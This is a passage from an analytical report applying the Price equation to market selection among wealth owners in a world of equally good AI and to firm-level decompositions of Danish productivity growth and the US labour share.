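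The defenders have meanwhile conceded part of the argument about causes. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, calls the equation a notation that is useful because it connects fields, in this case natural selection and the methods for training neural networks. Frank (2026), in *Causal attribution by the chain rule*, states that splitting a change into parts is pure algebra with no causal meaning. The parts take on causal meaning when the analyst chooses a what-if comparison and decides what to hold fixed. Economists face the same choice when they divide the wage gap between two groups into a part due to differences in characteristics such as education and a part due to different pay for the same characteristics. They have studied for decades how much the answer depends on which group serves as the standard. Frank also cites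 2020 work by Okasha and the philosopher Jun Otsuka that uses formal methods of causal inference to interpret the Price equation causally.

The coalitions' contribution to restraint in the first period depends on what the actual result is compared with. If nobody had repaired anything for anyone else, the restrained share would have ended at 0.444 instead of 0.517, which makes the contribution 0.072. If the same total benefit had been spread evenly over all eight owners, the share would have ended at 0.467, which makes the contribution 0.050. This second figure equals the group part of the contextual analysis, 0.075, divided by the average growth of 1.5. Dividing the between-group term by the same 1.5 gives 0.042, which is how much the restrained share would have risen if every owner had grown at its coalition's average rate.

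## Individual owners: who accumulates wealth when everyone's AI is equally good

Economists were debating which owners grow richer well before Price wrote down his equation. Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that businesses acting as if they maximised returns get the resources to expand, while the rest shrink. Paul Cootner made a similar case in 1964 that investors who forecast better than average gain wealth, so their forecasts have a growing influence on prices. Lawrence Blume and David Easley later named this idea the market selection hypothesis. According to *Asset Prices, Market Selection and Belief Heterogeneity* (Beker, 2016), *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?* (Sandroni, 2000) gave the first reasonably general conditions under which it is true. *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) then extended the result and showed where it fails.

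The unit of selection in this work is the single owner, and nearly all the change is in the Price equation's selection term. Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, say they left out imitation deliberately, partly because wealth in large financial markets may change hands much faster than people learn from one another. They also see no counterpart in markets to genetic transmission. The Price equation does not need one, because an owner who lasts the year counts as their own descendant.

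### The survival index

In the basic model, a fixed number of owners live forever and trade claims on a single good. Owners differ in how much they enjoy each level of consumption, in what they believe about future events, and in patience. The discount factor β measures patience. An owner with a β of 0.98 values a benefit next year at 98% of the same benefit now. Markets are complete, so for every event that could affect anyone's fortunes, an owner can buy or sell a claim that pays only if the event happens. The total amount of the good stays between fixed limits.

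An owner's long-run fate then depends on a single number, the survival index:

**s = log β − I**

I is the divergence of the owner's beliefs from the truth. It is the sum, over all possible events, of the true probability times the logarithm of the true probability divided by the believed one. I is zero for an owner whose beliefs are correct and positive for everyone else. Blume and Easley prove that any owner whose index is below the highest in the economy vanishes, meaning that its consumption tends to zero with probability one.

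Suppose that each period's fortunes depend on the toss of a fair coin:

| Owner | Discount factor β | Believed chance of heads | log β | Divergence I | Survival index s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.98 | 50% | −0.0202 | 0 | −0.0202 |
| D | 0.96 | 50% | −0.0408 | 0 | −0.0408 |
| E | 0.98 | 60% | −0.0202 | 0.0204 | −0.0406 |

C outlasts both D and E. E's mistake about the coin hurts E only very slightly less than D's impatience hurts D, so if D and E were alone in the economy, E would very slowly take over despite being wrong. *The Market Organism* (Blume and Easley, 2006) describes this as one way prices can stay wrong permanently, because the owner who ends up setting them is patient but not well informed.

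Attitudes to risk do not appear in the index at all, which is surprising, because a cautious investor and a bold one hold very different portfolios. The reason lies in what trade does. Owners go on trading until no further exchange would benefit both sides, and at that point any two of them satisfy

u₂′ / u₁′ = K × (β₁/β₂)ᵗ × (P₁/P₂)

Here u′ is an owner's marginal utility, the value it puts on a little more consumption in period t. K is a constant that reflects starting wealth, and P is the probability the owner gave in advance to the sequence of events that then occurred. Over many periods, the logarithm of the right-hand side changes by s₁ − s₂ per period on average. If owner 1 has the higher index, the ratio therefore grows without limit, so either u₂′ grows without limit or u₁′ falls to zero. But u₁′ could fall to zero only if owner 1's consumption grew without limit, and total consumption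 is limited. So u₂′ must grow without limit, which means that owner 2's consumption falls toward zero. Risk attitudes affect the shape of u, which appears only on the left, so they change how fast owner 2's consumption declines but can't prevent the decline.

C and D hold the same beliefs, so P₁/P₂ is 1 and the ratio after 100 periods is (0.98/0.96)¹⁰⁰, or about 7.9. If both have logarithmic utility (marginal utility is 1 divided by consumption), C's consumption grows 7.9-fold relative to D's. If marginal utility is instead 1 divided by the square of consumption, the factor is only 2.8, but D still ends up with nothing.

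An owner with logarithmic utility consumes the fraction 1 − β of its wealth each period, so C consumes 2% and D 4%. If they start with equal wealth, C's consumption overtakes D's after 34 periods, and C owns 89% of the wealth after 100. Neither Sandroni nor Blume and Easley use the Price equation, but it applies easily here. If the trait is the discount factor, the transmission term is zero because no owner's discount factor changes, and selection alone raises the wealth-weighted average from 0.970 to 0.978 over the 100 periods.

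### Equally good AI leaves patience to decide

If every owner has an AI that forecasts equally well, the divergence I is the same for all of them, and log β alone determines the order of their indices. Owners would then be selected on patience and no longer on accuracy. This is an inference from the theorem, which was not written about AI. At present, accuracy can offset patience, and D's accuracy nearly offsets E's greater patience. Once AI corrects E's view of the coin, E draws away from D as fast as C does.

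"Patient" in this sense covers more than thrifty people. A university endowment or a sovereign wealth fund may have a higher discount factor than any family, and so may a person who wants a very large monument a thousand years from now. Impatient owners include those who give most of their income to people who need it today.

The premise that everyone's AI is equally good is demanding, because small differences in how investors learn can decide who survives. *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos, 2025) compares two kinds of automated investor. Bayesian learners start with a list of candidate models of the market and reweight them as results come in. No-regret learners adjust to their own gains and losses without such a list, and guarantee only a small shortfall, called regret, against the best fixed rule in hindsight. An investor survives if and only if its regret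 stays within a fixed amount of every competitor's. A no-regret learner whose regret grows as slowly as the logarithm of time still vanishes if it faces a Bayesian with the right model on its list. But if the right model is missing, or the Bayesian makes tiny random errors in its updates, the Bayesian vanishes instead.

So one client could eventually lose everything even if the two AI advisers performed almost identically. If the first investor's regret exceeds the second's by half the logarithm of the number of periods, the second's wealth relative to the first's grows tenfold in 100 periods and 32-fold in 1,000. The patience gap between C and D produces a factor of 7.9 in 100 periods and about 900 million in 1,000. Slight differences between learning methods could therefore matter as much as patience over the first 100 periods, but hardly at all later.

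People who use the same model can still get different advice. In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) had 1,000 American adults write requests for help with spending and investing, gave the usable ones to GPT-5.2, and simulated the lives of people who followed the answers every year. Simulated wealth at age 60 was about 5% higher when the prompts came from men, from people with more financial knowledge, or from people who had asked an AI about money before. The model advised men to hold more shares than women. Two thirds of that difference came from what men and women wrote, and the rest appeared when identical prompts were labelled with a different gender. These gaps are small compared with the effect of patience, which would double C's wealth relative to D's in 35 years.

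The same simulations raise a bigger difficulty, which is that if everybody followed the AI's advice on saving, owners would become more alike in patience and the selection term would shrink. To reproduce the saving that GPT-5.2 recommended, Choukhmane and colleagues needed a discount factor of 1.034, which would mean caring more about the future than about the present. A more structured prompt lowered it to 0.99, while the newer GPT-5.6 Terra, with the ordinary prompts, gave 1.032. But an obedient AI will plan for spending if its owner insists, and Choukhmane and colleagues studied the effects of following the advice, not how many people follow it. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026) cites earlier research in which the investors with most to gain from guidance were often the least likely to get it or act on it. If the same is true of AI advice, the people who follow it will mostly be those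 who already save.

### Incomplete markets and growing economies

Blume and Easley's survey describes a small economy in which an owner with a mistaken belief accumulates more wealth than an informed one. The two owners are equally patient and can save only by buying a single asset, which doubles their money every period. The informed owner knows this, but the other believes the asset triples their money and so saves more. The informed owner's share of their joint wealth is a half at date 1, 16% at date 5 and under 3% at date 10. In a complete market, the informed owner could sell the optimist a claim that pays only if the money triples, and keep the price every time. No such claim exists here, so the optimist never loses money by betting on the mistaken belief and benefits from the extra saving.

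Good AI would correct the optimist's beliefs and end this contest, but it wouldn't complete the market. In incomplete markets, the shape of owners' utility functions can decide who survives, even in the long run. Guerdjikova and Quiggin (2019) show that owners with correct beliefs and equal patience all survive even when some can trade only in a coarser version of the claims available to others. A surviving owner may still have only a very small share.

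The theorem also needs total resources to stay bounded, and AI that speeds up growth would violate that condition. Blume and Easley work out what happens for a common family of utility functions in which a number γ measures how quickly the appetite for more declines as an owner gets richer. If the economy grows at rate g, the index becomes

s + (1 − γ)g

If C has a γ of 2 and D still has logarithmic utility (γ = 1), C still outlasts D when growth is 2% a period. At 3%, D outlasts C despite being less patient, because C expects to be rich later anyway and prefers to consume some of that wealth early. Blume and Easley stress that risk does not cause this, since the same thing happens in an economy without uncertainty.

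For owners of AI, this may matter more than patience. An owner who wants a comfortable life for a family has a high γ, because more money adds little after a certain point, while one who wants as many data centres as possible has a γ near zero. By the formula, at 10% growth the difference between a γ of 2 and a γ of 0.5 has about seven times the effect of the patience gap between C and D, so fast growth would favour owners who keep wanting more however much they have.

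Massari (2019), in *Market selection in large economies*, adds an exception. If owners are so numerous and their beliefs so varied that somebody is always right by luck, the lucky ones can drive out those with real knowledge. This exception depends on disagreement, so it wouldn't apply if equally good AI gave every owner the same forecasts.

### How much returns differ between owners

In the theorem, everyone faces the same prices, but real owners earn very different returns. Fagereng, Guiso and colleagues (2020) measured these differences in *Heterogeneity and Persistence in Returns to Wealth*, using tax records for everyone in Norway. Between 2005 and 2015, the average real return on net worth, weighted by wealth, was 3.8% a year. People at the 90th percentile of wealth had returns about 18 percentage points higher than people at the 10th, many of whom had expensive debts. In the United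 States, Xavier (2020) found yearly returns of 3.6% at the 20th percentile and 8.3% at the 99th.

For selection, it matters whether the same people earn high returns year after year. Fagereng and colleagues could explain a third of the variation in returns with observable factors such as wealth and portfolio risk, and half when they also allowed each person a permanent advantage or handicap. The permanent part has a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points. Someone who earns 8.8% a year instead of 3.8% and saves in the same way ends up about five times as rich after 35 years, so return differences of this size matter considerably more than the patience gap in the example.

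Equally good AI could remove some of the permanent differences in people's returns on wealth, since some seem to reflect skill or attention. These differences show up even in insured bank deposits, where higher returns can't be a reward for risk, and better advice could quickly close that gap. But the differences are largest in private businesses. Among Norwegians in the poorest tenth, 21% of business owners reached the richest tenth within 11 years, compared with 7% of everyone else. AI may help people run businesses, but it can't give everybody a stake in the best ones. Ebrahimian and Ljungqvist (2026), in *Private Innovation and Wealth Inequality*, model an economy in which only the rich can invest in innovative private firms. The wealth share of the richest 1% of Americans rose by about 13 percentage points from 1979 to 2015. Their model produces 9 of those points, while a standard model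 with equal returns produces less than one.

Wealth also depends on how much people save. In *Why Are the Wealthiest So Wealthy?*, Hubmer, Halvorsen and colleagues (2025) followed Norwegian households from 1993 to 2019 to explain why the top 0.1% were so much wealthier than the median household in late middle age. Higher saving rates accounted for 36% of the difference, inheritances for 31%, returns for 28% and income from work for 5%. If AI made everyone's returns equal and changed nothing else, saving would account for half of the remaining difference. This calculation is crude because the components affect one another, and a high saving rate may reflect a high income more than patience.

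How wealthy households are when AI takes over most work may also matter. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) presents a model that assumes households that are richer at that point get more of the AI labour.

If they obtain it in proportion to wealth, a household that is 10% richer gets 10% more, and under stronger versions of the assumption most of it goes to the very richest. Households that save before that day would then earn the usual return on their savings and also get a larger share.

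### Can other owners copy the winners?

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gave a reason to think that owners with good aims need not lose to ruthless ones. Under what he called the strategy-stealing assumption, an owner with better aims can copy whatever a ruthless owner does to gain resources, then spend the proceeds on something better. The usual example is a contest between a person who wants happiness and a machine whose goal is to make paperclips. Both should invest, build and defend themselves in the same way until it is time to use what they have gathered.

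In a 2025 talk, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked when this fails. He sets aside races that leave everybody worse off, such as arms races, because all sides have a reason to agree to stop. His harder case is beings he compares to locusts, who want only to grow and consume as fast as possible. On reaching a new galaxy, they might burn all of it to travel 1% faster to the next. The paperclip machine would find that wasteful and sign a treaty against it, but the locusts would gain nothing from one. Carlsmith also lists other handicaps for good owners, who may refuse to lie or steal, may have frail human beings to protect, and may spend effort making sure their successors share their values.

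The survival index supports Christiano's argument only for aims that can wait. Someone who wants to help people in the distant future can save as much as C does and lose nothing by it. But if D's aim is to feed people who are hungry this year, copying C would mean cutting its spending from 4% of wealth to 2% and feeding half as many. D's discount factor is part of what it wants, so D can't adopt C's without giving up some of its aim. Even C falls behind an owner who never spends. With equal returns, the ratio of that owner's wealth to C's would grow 7.5-fold in 100 periods. Blume and Easley's owners all want to consume something, so pure growth is only a limiting case of their model.

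Their model excludes the rest of Carlsmith's list. It assumes property is secure, so a liar or a thief has no advantage. Burning a galaxy for speed would count as a higher return, which the model rules out by giving everybody the same prices.

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, is more hopeful about competition. In a talk published in January 2026, he points to plankton, which compete fiercely in a fairly uniform ocean yet have remained diverse. Energy spent on one ability is not available for another, each species creates openings for others, and when one species becomes very common, other species benefit from specialising against it. Millidge argues that friendship, fairness and anger at cheats evolved under competition because they helped groups cooperate, and that societies of AI systems might develop something similar. He says this requires roughly equal power, trade that benefits both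 sides, and participants who remember who cheated. He thinks AI could undermine several of these conditions, for instance by widening gaps in power.

Nothing in the survival index protects rare types of owner in the way that rivals protect rare plankton. C's advantage over D is the same when C owns half of everything as when it owns 99%. Patient owners may push down the return on capital as they save more, but the return falls for D as well. In the Norwegian data, returns rise with wealth, which is even less favourable to owners with little. Market selection therefore erodes rough equality of power, which is Millidge's first condition.

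On the other hand, the theorem gives no reason to expect all owners to become alike. The index doesn't include utility, so what an owner enjoys, whether poetry or yachts, doesn't affect its survival. Sandroni shows that owners with equal patience and accurate beliefs all survive. Kindness is at risk if it uses up capital now, but it is safe if it costs nothing, and it could even raise returns if it improves cooperation. Millidge also distinguishes being more powerful than anybody else from being more powerful than everybody else together. Until C is more powerful than all the others together, they can still combine against it, for example by taxing it in a state with working elections.

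### Taxes, spending limits and heirs

Many taxes would not change selection on patience. A flat tax of 1% a year on wealth takes the same proportion from C and D, so the 7.9-fold change remains. The same is true of a flat tax on income from capital if both earn the same return. Giving the proceeds back equally limits C's share. If the state collects 1% of all wealth each period and pays half of the proceeds to each owner, and both continue to save at their old rates, C's share settles at 81% instead of approaching 100%. At 2%, it settles at 71%. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has proposed something similar. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes him in favour of taxing capital instead of labour and distributing ownership to citizens.

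The choice between taxing wealth and taxing capital income matters more when owners earn different returns. Taxes in Norway cut the gap in returns between the 10th and 90th percentiles from 18 percentage points to 10, which Fagereng and colleagues attribute to higher rates on larger fortunes and capital incomes. A tax on capital income falls hardest on those who earn the most from their capital. Equitable Growth's *Wealthier individuals receive higher returns to wealth* warns that replacing it with a wealth tax would lower their taxes and might widen the gap in returns.

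Limits on borrowing can also protect the impatient. In the theorem, D ends up with nothing because it can sell claims on all its future income. If the law prevents people from pledging their future wages, D keeps at least those wages, however little it saves. *A Case for Incomplete Markets* (Blume, Cogley and colleagues, 2015) describes circumstances in which such restrictions make people better off when their beliefs differ. For impatient owners, the protection is worth only as much as their wages, which may be very little if AI takes over most work.

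The theorem leaves out death. Over a generation of 30 years, C's wealth grows 1.86-fold relative to D's. If C has two heirs and D has one, each of C's heirs is slightly poorer than D's heir, but C's heirs together still own 65% of the capital. If they are as patient as C was, dividing the estate does not slow selection. Inheritance changes the capital-weighted average discount factor only if heirs differ from their parents in patience. Suppose that heirs keep only half of their parent's difference from the original average. The average discount factor, which had risen from 0.970 to 0.973, then falls to 0.9715, and the gap in patience is half as large in the next generation.

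Heirs seem to differ from their parents. Fagereng and colleagues find that parents' and children's returns are correlated, but the children of parents with the highest returns tend to have returns closer to the average. InvestmentNews' *What history says about the fleeting fortunes of America's wealthiest families* (2025) reports on a study of American families from 1850 to 1940 in which many of the richest lost their position and their descendants rarely regained it.

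Obedient AI could weaken this counter-force. The use of a family fortune often changes because the founder dies and someone else takes control. If the law lets the founder leave the money in a perpetual trust, with an AI that keeps following the founder's instructions, the capital no longer passes to anyone who might want to spend it.

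## Firms: productivity growth in Denmark and labour's share of income in the United States

The theory of market selection assumes that owners live forever and that no new ones join them. Real firms open, close and change their methods every year. Statistical offices record much of this, so economists can measure the terms of the Price equation for firms instead of assuming them. Many have done so without using its name, through a formula for productivity growth that the economists Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and C. J. Krizan published in 1998. Holm (2014), in *The significance of structural transformation to productivity growth*, shows that their formula is the Price equation with extra terms for firms that open or close. Others have applied similar formulas to the share of income that firms pay to their workers, which bears much more directly on whether people keep control over resources.

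### From the Price equation to the productivity formula

Let zᵢ be a firm's labour productivity, which is its value added (sales minus what it pays other firms for materials and services) per full-time worker. Let qᵢ be its share of all workers, so that its fitness wᵢ is the factor by which its workforce grows. Because qᵢwᵢ/W equals the firm's new share qᵢ′, dividing the Price equation by W turns its two terms into

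selection: Σ (qᵢ′ − qᵢ)(zᵢ − Z)

learning: Σ qᵢ′Δzᵢ

The selection term is positive when workers move toward firms that were more productive than average at the start. Holm calls the transmission term "learning", although it includes changes for the worse.

A firm that opens during the period has no starting productivity, and one that closes has no final productivity. Holm therefore limits both sums to firms that exist throughout, and adds

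entry: Σ qᵢ′(zᵢ′ − Z), over new firms

exit: −Σ qᵢ(zᵢ − Z), over firms that closed

The exit term is part of selection. A closed firm has a fitness of zero and a final share of zero, so the selection formula gives −qᵢ(zᵢ − Z), which equals its exit term. Entry is different because a new firm has no ancestor in the data. Its contribution depends on the benchmark, which here is the average firm at the start of the period.

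Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan also divide learning into Σ qᵢΔzᵢ, the improvement that would have occurred if firms had kept their old sizes, and Σ (qᵢ′ − qᵢ)Δzᵢ, a cross term that is positive when the firms that improve also grow. The Price equation keeps both inside the transmission term. A disagreement about American wages depends on whether the cross term is counted separately.

Holm then substitutes the equation into itself, treating industries as the earlier example treated coalitions. This splits selection into industry selection, in which workers move between industries, and firm selection, in which they move between firms in the same industry.

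### Danish firms from 1992 to 2010

Holm applied this to Danish private firms with at least eight full-time workers. Statistics Denmark had one database for 1992 to 1999 and another for 2000 to 2010. It calculated value added differently in each, so Holm treated them separately. Some industries, such as farming and banking, are missing, but the firms employed over 90% of private-sector workers in the first period and about 80% in the second. The figures are percentage points of productivity growth over each whole period.

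| | 1992–1999 | 2000–2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Industry selection | −0.76 | 3.34 |
| Firm selection | 2.19 | 4.86 |
| Learning | −0.22 | 6.89 |
| Entry | 1.18 | 6.28 |
| Exit | 1.03 | 1.23 |
| Total growth | 3.42 | 22.61 |

In the 1990s, Danish firms that stayed in business became slightly less productive on balance. Overall productivity still rose because workers moved to more productive firms (selection) and weak firms closed (exit). Selection and exit together account for 94% of the growth. In the 2000s, learning contributed the most, at 30%, followed closely by the entry of new firms.

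Industry selection was negative in the 1990s because workers were moving from manufacturing into services and construction, where each worker has less machinery and adds less value. Suppose a dairy loses a worker and the best-run shop in Denmark hires one. The one-level formula counts this as a move toward low productivity, since even a very good shop may add less value per worker than a dairy. The two-level formula records a gain among shops and a loss between industries. It therefore gives 2.19 points of firm selection in the 1990s, while the one-level formula gives only 1.81 points of selection in total. In the 2000s the industry term became positive, partly because low-productivity furniture makers shrank while pharmaceutical firms grew.

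The industry term measures a change in the mix of activities rather than one industry defeating another, because industries such as dairies and shops don't compete as teams in the way that coalitions A and B did. Holm argues that how much labour an industry employs depends largely on what customers want and on relative prices. If every computer maker becomes more efficient and competition makes them pass the savings on to customers, prices fall and the industry need not attract more workers. Danish consumer prices for computers fell by 80% between 2000 and 2013.

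A simpler problem with the large entry term for the 2000s is that the usual formula compares new firms with average productivity at the start of the period. Melitz and Polanec (2015), in *Dynamic Olley-Pakes productivity decomposition with entry and exit*, imagine an economy of identical firms whose productivity all grows at the same rate. Replacing some of them with equally productive new firms doesn't change overall growth, yet the formula credits the new firms with part of it. By this reasoning, new firms that employed 28% of Danish workers in 2010 would have contributed 6.3 points, about as much as Holm reports, even if they were no more productive than other firms. Melitz and Polanec instead compare new firms with survivors in the same year. In Slovenia, where manufacturing productivity rose by 40% to 50% between 1995 and 2000, their method made the estimated contribution of shifts among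 surviving firms two to three times larger.

### One long interval or many short ones

Holm also measured Danish productivity growth over the same eight years, 2000 to 2008, in four ways. Productivity grew by 16.80%, and the parts in each row add up to that total, apart from rounding.

| Intervals | Industry selection | Firm selection | Learning | Entry | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of 8 years | 1.06 | 4.76 | 4.88 | 4.92 | 1.17 |
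| Two of 4 years | −0.05 | 8.46 | 3.21 | 1.92 | 3.25 |
| Four of 2 years | 0.59 | 9.22 | 2.46 | 0.51 | 4.02 |
| Eight of 1 year | 0.17 | 17.19 | −3.67 | −1.07 | 4.18 |

Firm selection accounts for 28% of Denmark's productivity growth when the whole period is treated as one interval, and for slightly more than 100% when the effects for each year are added up.

The difference arises because the selection term links a firm's growth to its productivity at the start of the interval. Suppose a firm had average productivity in 2000, became highly productive in 2003 and hired heavily until 2008. A single calculation over the eight years treats it as an average firm that grew, so its growth adds nothing to selection and its improvement counts as learning. Yearly calculations count its hiring after 2003 as selection, because it was already highly productive by then. The length of the interval also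 affects the contribution of new firms. They tend to start below their industry's average productivity, so entry lowers productivity in the yearly figures. The eight-year figure includes only the new firms that survived until 2008, and many of them had time to improve.

The negative learning in the yearly figures may come partly from how Holm measures firm size. A firm that hires ahead of demand gains workers immediately but output only later, so hiring increases its weight and temporarily lowers its productivity. Holm does not analyse the learning term, so the size of this effect is unknown. Firm selection also does not always rise as the intervals get shorter. For 1992 to 1998, it was 3.59 points over one six-year interval, 9.80 over three two-year intervals and 7.15 over six one-year intervals.

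Two studies of selection among firms are therefore hard to compare unless they use the same interval. The right interval presumably depends on how quickly firms change. If a firm can copy a new AI configuration in an afternoon, even a year is a long interval, and much of the change that happened through selection would appear as learning in yearly accounts.

Firm selection also seems to vary with the business cycle. In yearly figures, it contributed 11.56 points during the stagnation of 2000 to 2003, 4.52 during the four years of expansion that followed and 3.20 during the contraction of 2007 to 2010. Holm had expected selection to be stronger in bad times, when firms must pay for idle capacity. The stagnation fits that expectation but the contraction doesn't, perhaps because the downturn hit good and bad firms unpredictably. Holm calls these inferences somewhat speculative.

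### How a correlation of 0.03 can produce most of the growth

Selection accounts for 83% of productivity growth from 2007 to 2010, measured in one step and without separating industries. Yet the correlation between a firm's productivity in 2007 and its growth over the next three years, weighted by size, was only 0.03, on a scale where 0 means no straight-line relation and 1 a perfect one.

The two figures are compatible because the selection term is the slope of growth on productivity multiplied by the variance of productivity, so it can be large even when the slope is tiny, provided that firms differ enormously in productivity. Suppose, as an invented example, that the standard deviation of productivity is twice its average and the standard deviation of growth factors is 0.7. With a correlation of 0.03, the covariance is 0.03 × 0.7 × 2 = 0.042 times average productivity. If total employment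 stays about level, selection then raises the average by roughly 4%, close to the Danish figure. Yet a firm with twice the average productivity outgrows an average firm by only about one percentage point over the three years, and productivity explains about 0.1% of the variance in growth. When Holm used the firms' ranks rather than their actual values, the correlation was 0.18, which suggests that a straight line describes the relation poorly.

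The same could be true of owners with obedient AI. What they spend on people could range from almost nothing to almost everything. With a variance that large, the average could be falling fast even if a study found a negligible correlation between that spending and growth.

### Profit, prices and efficiency

Holm measures value added in money, so a firm that can charge high prices counts as productive even if it is wasteful. In *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency*, Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson (2005) separated prices from efficiency for American plants that make eleven very uniform products, including white bread, ready-mixed concrete, block ice and roasted coffee. Because the quality of each product varies little, they could count physical output and treat differences in price as differences in demand.

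In their model, a plant's prospects depend on

profitability = strength of demand for its product − cost of making one unit

and plants below a certain level of profitability close. An efficient plant has low costs, but a less efficient one can match it by having more loyal customers or fewer rivals nearby.

In the data, efficient plants charged lower prices, so sales figures understated their advantage. New plants were physically more efficient than established ones, but they also charged less, so their lead measured in money was small and sometimes absent. Plants were more likely to close if they had low efficiency or weak demand, and demand mattered more. The 2008 version of *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency* concludes that earlier work mixed up the opposing effects of efficiency and demand on survival, and so understated both.

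The Danish selection term therefore measures workers' movement toward firms that earned more per worker for any reason, and some of those firms may have had strong brands instead of good methods. Foster and colleagues do not discuss AI, but their result also suggests a parallel to the argument about patience. If every firm had equally good AI, production costs might converge, and survival would then depend even more on demand. An owner who used AI mainly to win customers' loyalty could outgrow one who used it to make better bread.

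### Logarithms and incomplete samples

Economists usually apply these decompositions to the logarithm of productivity, because differences in logarithms approximate percentage changes. Bruhn, Grebel and Nesta (2023), in *The fallacy in productivity decomposition*, give an example of how this misstates firms' contributions to growth. Two firms each employ a tenth of an industry's workers. One has a productivity of 50 and the other 150, the industry average is 100, and both improve by 10%. The first adds 0.5% to the industry's productivity and the second 1.5%, but in logarithms each appears to add 0.95%.

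Bruhn and colleagues then compared the two methods on French manufacturing firms from 2009 to 2018. For 2017, productivity growth was 5.07% in ordinary units and 3.72% in logarithms. For 2011, the contribution of new firms was slightly positive in ordinary units and negative in logarithms. Across narrowly defined industries, they judge 60% to 80% of the results prone to mismeasurement, depending on how much error one accepts. The Price equation also holds for logarithms, but it then describes the change in the average logarithm of productivity rather than in average productivity. Holm uses ordinary units, so this criticism does not apply to the Danish figures.

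Another problem arises when the data include only some of the firms. If a survey includes a firm one year and misses it the next, the firm can look as if it had closed. Cherniwchan and Najjar (2026), in *Sample Bias in Decompositions of Economic Dynamics*, show that the usual formulas give biased results when applied to samples, and that standard statistical methods can correct the bias for common types of survey. In Indian data, the bias meaningfully changed the account of how firms contributed to growth. Economists were already puzzled by studies of India's reforms after 1990, which found that productivity had risen inside factories without much movement of resources between them, although many of the reforms removed barriers to such movement. *Are We Undercounting Reallocation's Contribution to Growth?*, a working paper from the US Census Bureau, argues that the methods may have understated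 the movement. Holm's data are close to a full count but omit firms with fewer than eight full-time workers, so a firm that hires its eighth worker counts as new, and one that falls below eight counts as closed.

*Decomposing Aggregate Productivity*, another Census Bureau working paper, covers all American manufacturers from 1977 to 2012 but still finds the results extremely sensitive to how one measures a firm's productivity. Even the sign of the covariance between productivity and size can change with the method.

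### Labour's share of income in the United States

A firm's labour share is the fraction of its value added that it pays to its workers. If AI replaces workers, the labour share should be one of the first measures to fall.

Autor and colleagues (2020), in *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms*, argue that the national share fell because firms that already paid out little of their income to workers grew, and not because firms in general began to pay out less. In their model, "superstar" firms are so productive that they can serve a large part of the market with relatively few workers. When competition becomes tougher, customers move to them, and the national labour share falls even if no firm becomes less generous. To test this, they used the American economic censuses, which take place every five years, and a method adapted from Melitz and Polanec. It writes the average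 in each census as

Z = z̄ + Σ (qᵢ − q̄)(zᵢ − z̄)

where zᵢ is a firm's labour share, qᵢ is its share of all value added, and the bars mean averages in which every firm counts once, whatever its size. The second part becomes more negative when large firms have lower labour shares than small ones. Changes in it are what Autor and colleagues call reallocation. They apply the formula to firms present in both censuses and treat entry and exit separately.

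For manufacturing from 1982 to 2012, the changes in percentage points, summed over six five-year intervals, were as follows:

| | Payroll only | Payroll and benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Unweighted average of surviving firms | −2.93 | −0.24 |
| Reallocation among surviving firms | −13.15 | −18.67 |
| Exit | −5.14 | −5.46 |
| Entry | +5.15 | +5.89 |
| Total | −16.07 | −18.48 |

When benefits such as health insurance are included, the labour share of the average surviving firm hardly changed in thirty years. Labour's overall share of income fell almost entirely because large firms increasingly tended to have low labour shares. Firms that closed and new firms both had high labour shares, so their effects on the overall share nearly cancelled out.

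For the other five sectors, which include retail, services and finance, the only measure available from the censuses is payroll as a share of sales. In all five, reallocation lowered this share while the unweighted average rose. Even so, the overall share rose by 3.25 points in finance between 1992 and 2012, and slightly in services.

Autor and colleagues also compared manufacturing industries. Where the four largest firms' share of sales rose by 10 percentage points more over five years, labour's share of value added fell by about 1.5 points more. Labour's share also fell more in industries that already used a lot of capital, as it would if machines had become cheaper and replaced workers, but taking this into account barely changed the link with concentration. The link disappeared when they measured concentration by employment instead of sales, because some of the most dominant firms employ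 few people.

As in Denmark, the result depends on the level of grouping. When Autor and colleagues separated industries, reallocation between firms in the same industry accounted for 7.9 of the 16.1 points in the payroll measure, and shifts between industries accounted for another 2.2. Reallocation within industries was still the main part, but it was much smaller than the 13.15 points in the simpler calculation.

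### Did firms with low labour shares grow, or did growing firms lower theirs?

Kehrig and Vincent (2020), in *The Micro-Level Anatomy of the Labor Share Decline*, studied individual manufacturing sites over a longer period. Labour's share in American manufacturing fell from 61% in 1967 to 41% in 2012, while at the typical site it rose by more than 3 points. They agree with Autor and colleagues that value added moved toward sites with low labour shares. But they distinguish three ways in which this can happen, apart from sites opening and closing:

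| Name | What happens | Where it belongs in the Price equation |
|---|---|---|
| Big player | Sites that are already large lower their labour shares | Transmission |
| Superstar | Sites that already have low labour shares grow | Selection |
| Rising star | The same sites grow and lower their labour shares | Transmission |

Neither study uses the Price equation, so the last column is this report's addition, derived from the formulas. The rising-star effect is the cross term that Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan split off from learning. Kehrig and Vincent find that this effect drove the fall in labour's share, and that the other two effects and entry and exit did not. Autor and colleagues' reallocation figure can't show whether the fall was selection or transmission, because it includes the cross term. In the Price equation's terms, the fall in American manufacturing would be mostly transmission,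 even though the average firm's labour share barely changed.

A small example shows how that is possible. Ten firms each have a value added of 100 and a labour share of 60%. Over two years, one firm grows to 600 and its labour share falls to 20%, while the other nine don't change. Total value added is now 1,500, of which workers receive 660, so the national labour share has fallen from 60% to 44%. The unweighted average of the firms' labour shares has fallen only to 56%.

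| Method | Changes inside firms | Shifts between firms |
|---|---|---|
| Unweighted average and reallocation | −4 | −12 |
| Price equation, one two-year interval | −16 | 0 |
| Price equation, yearly, labour share falls first | −4 | −12 |
| Price equation, yearly, growth comes first | −16 | 0 |

Over the two years, selection is zero because all ten firms started with the same labour share. Yearly accounts record the firm's growth as selection if it replaces its workers before it grows, but not if it grows first. Figures five years apart can't show which came first, so some firms that look like rising stars from one census to the next may have been superstars for most of the years between.

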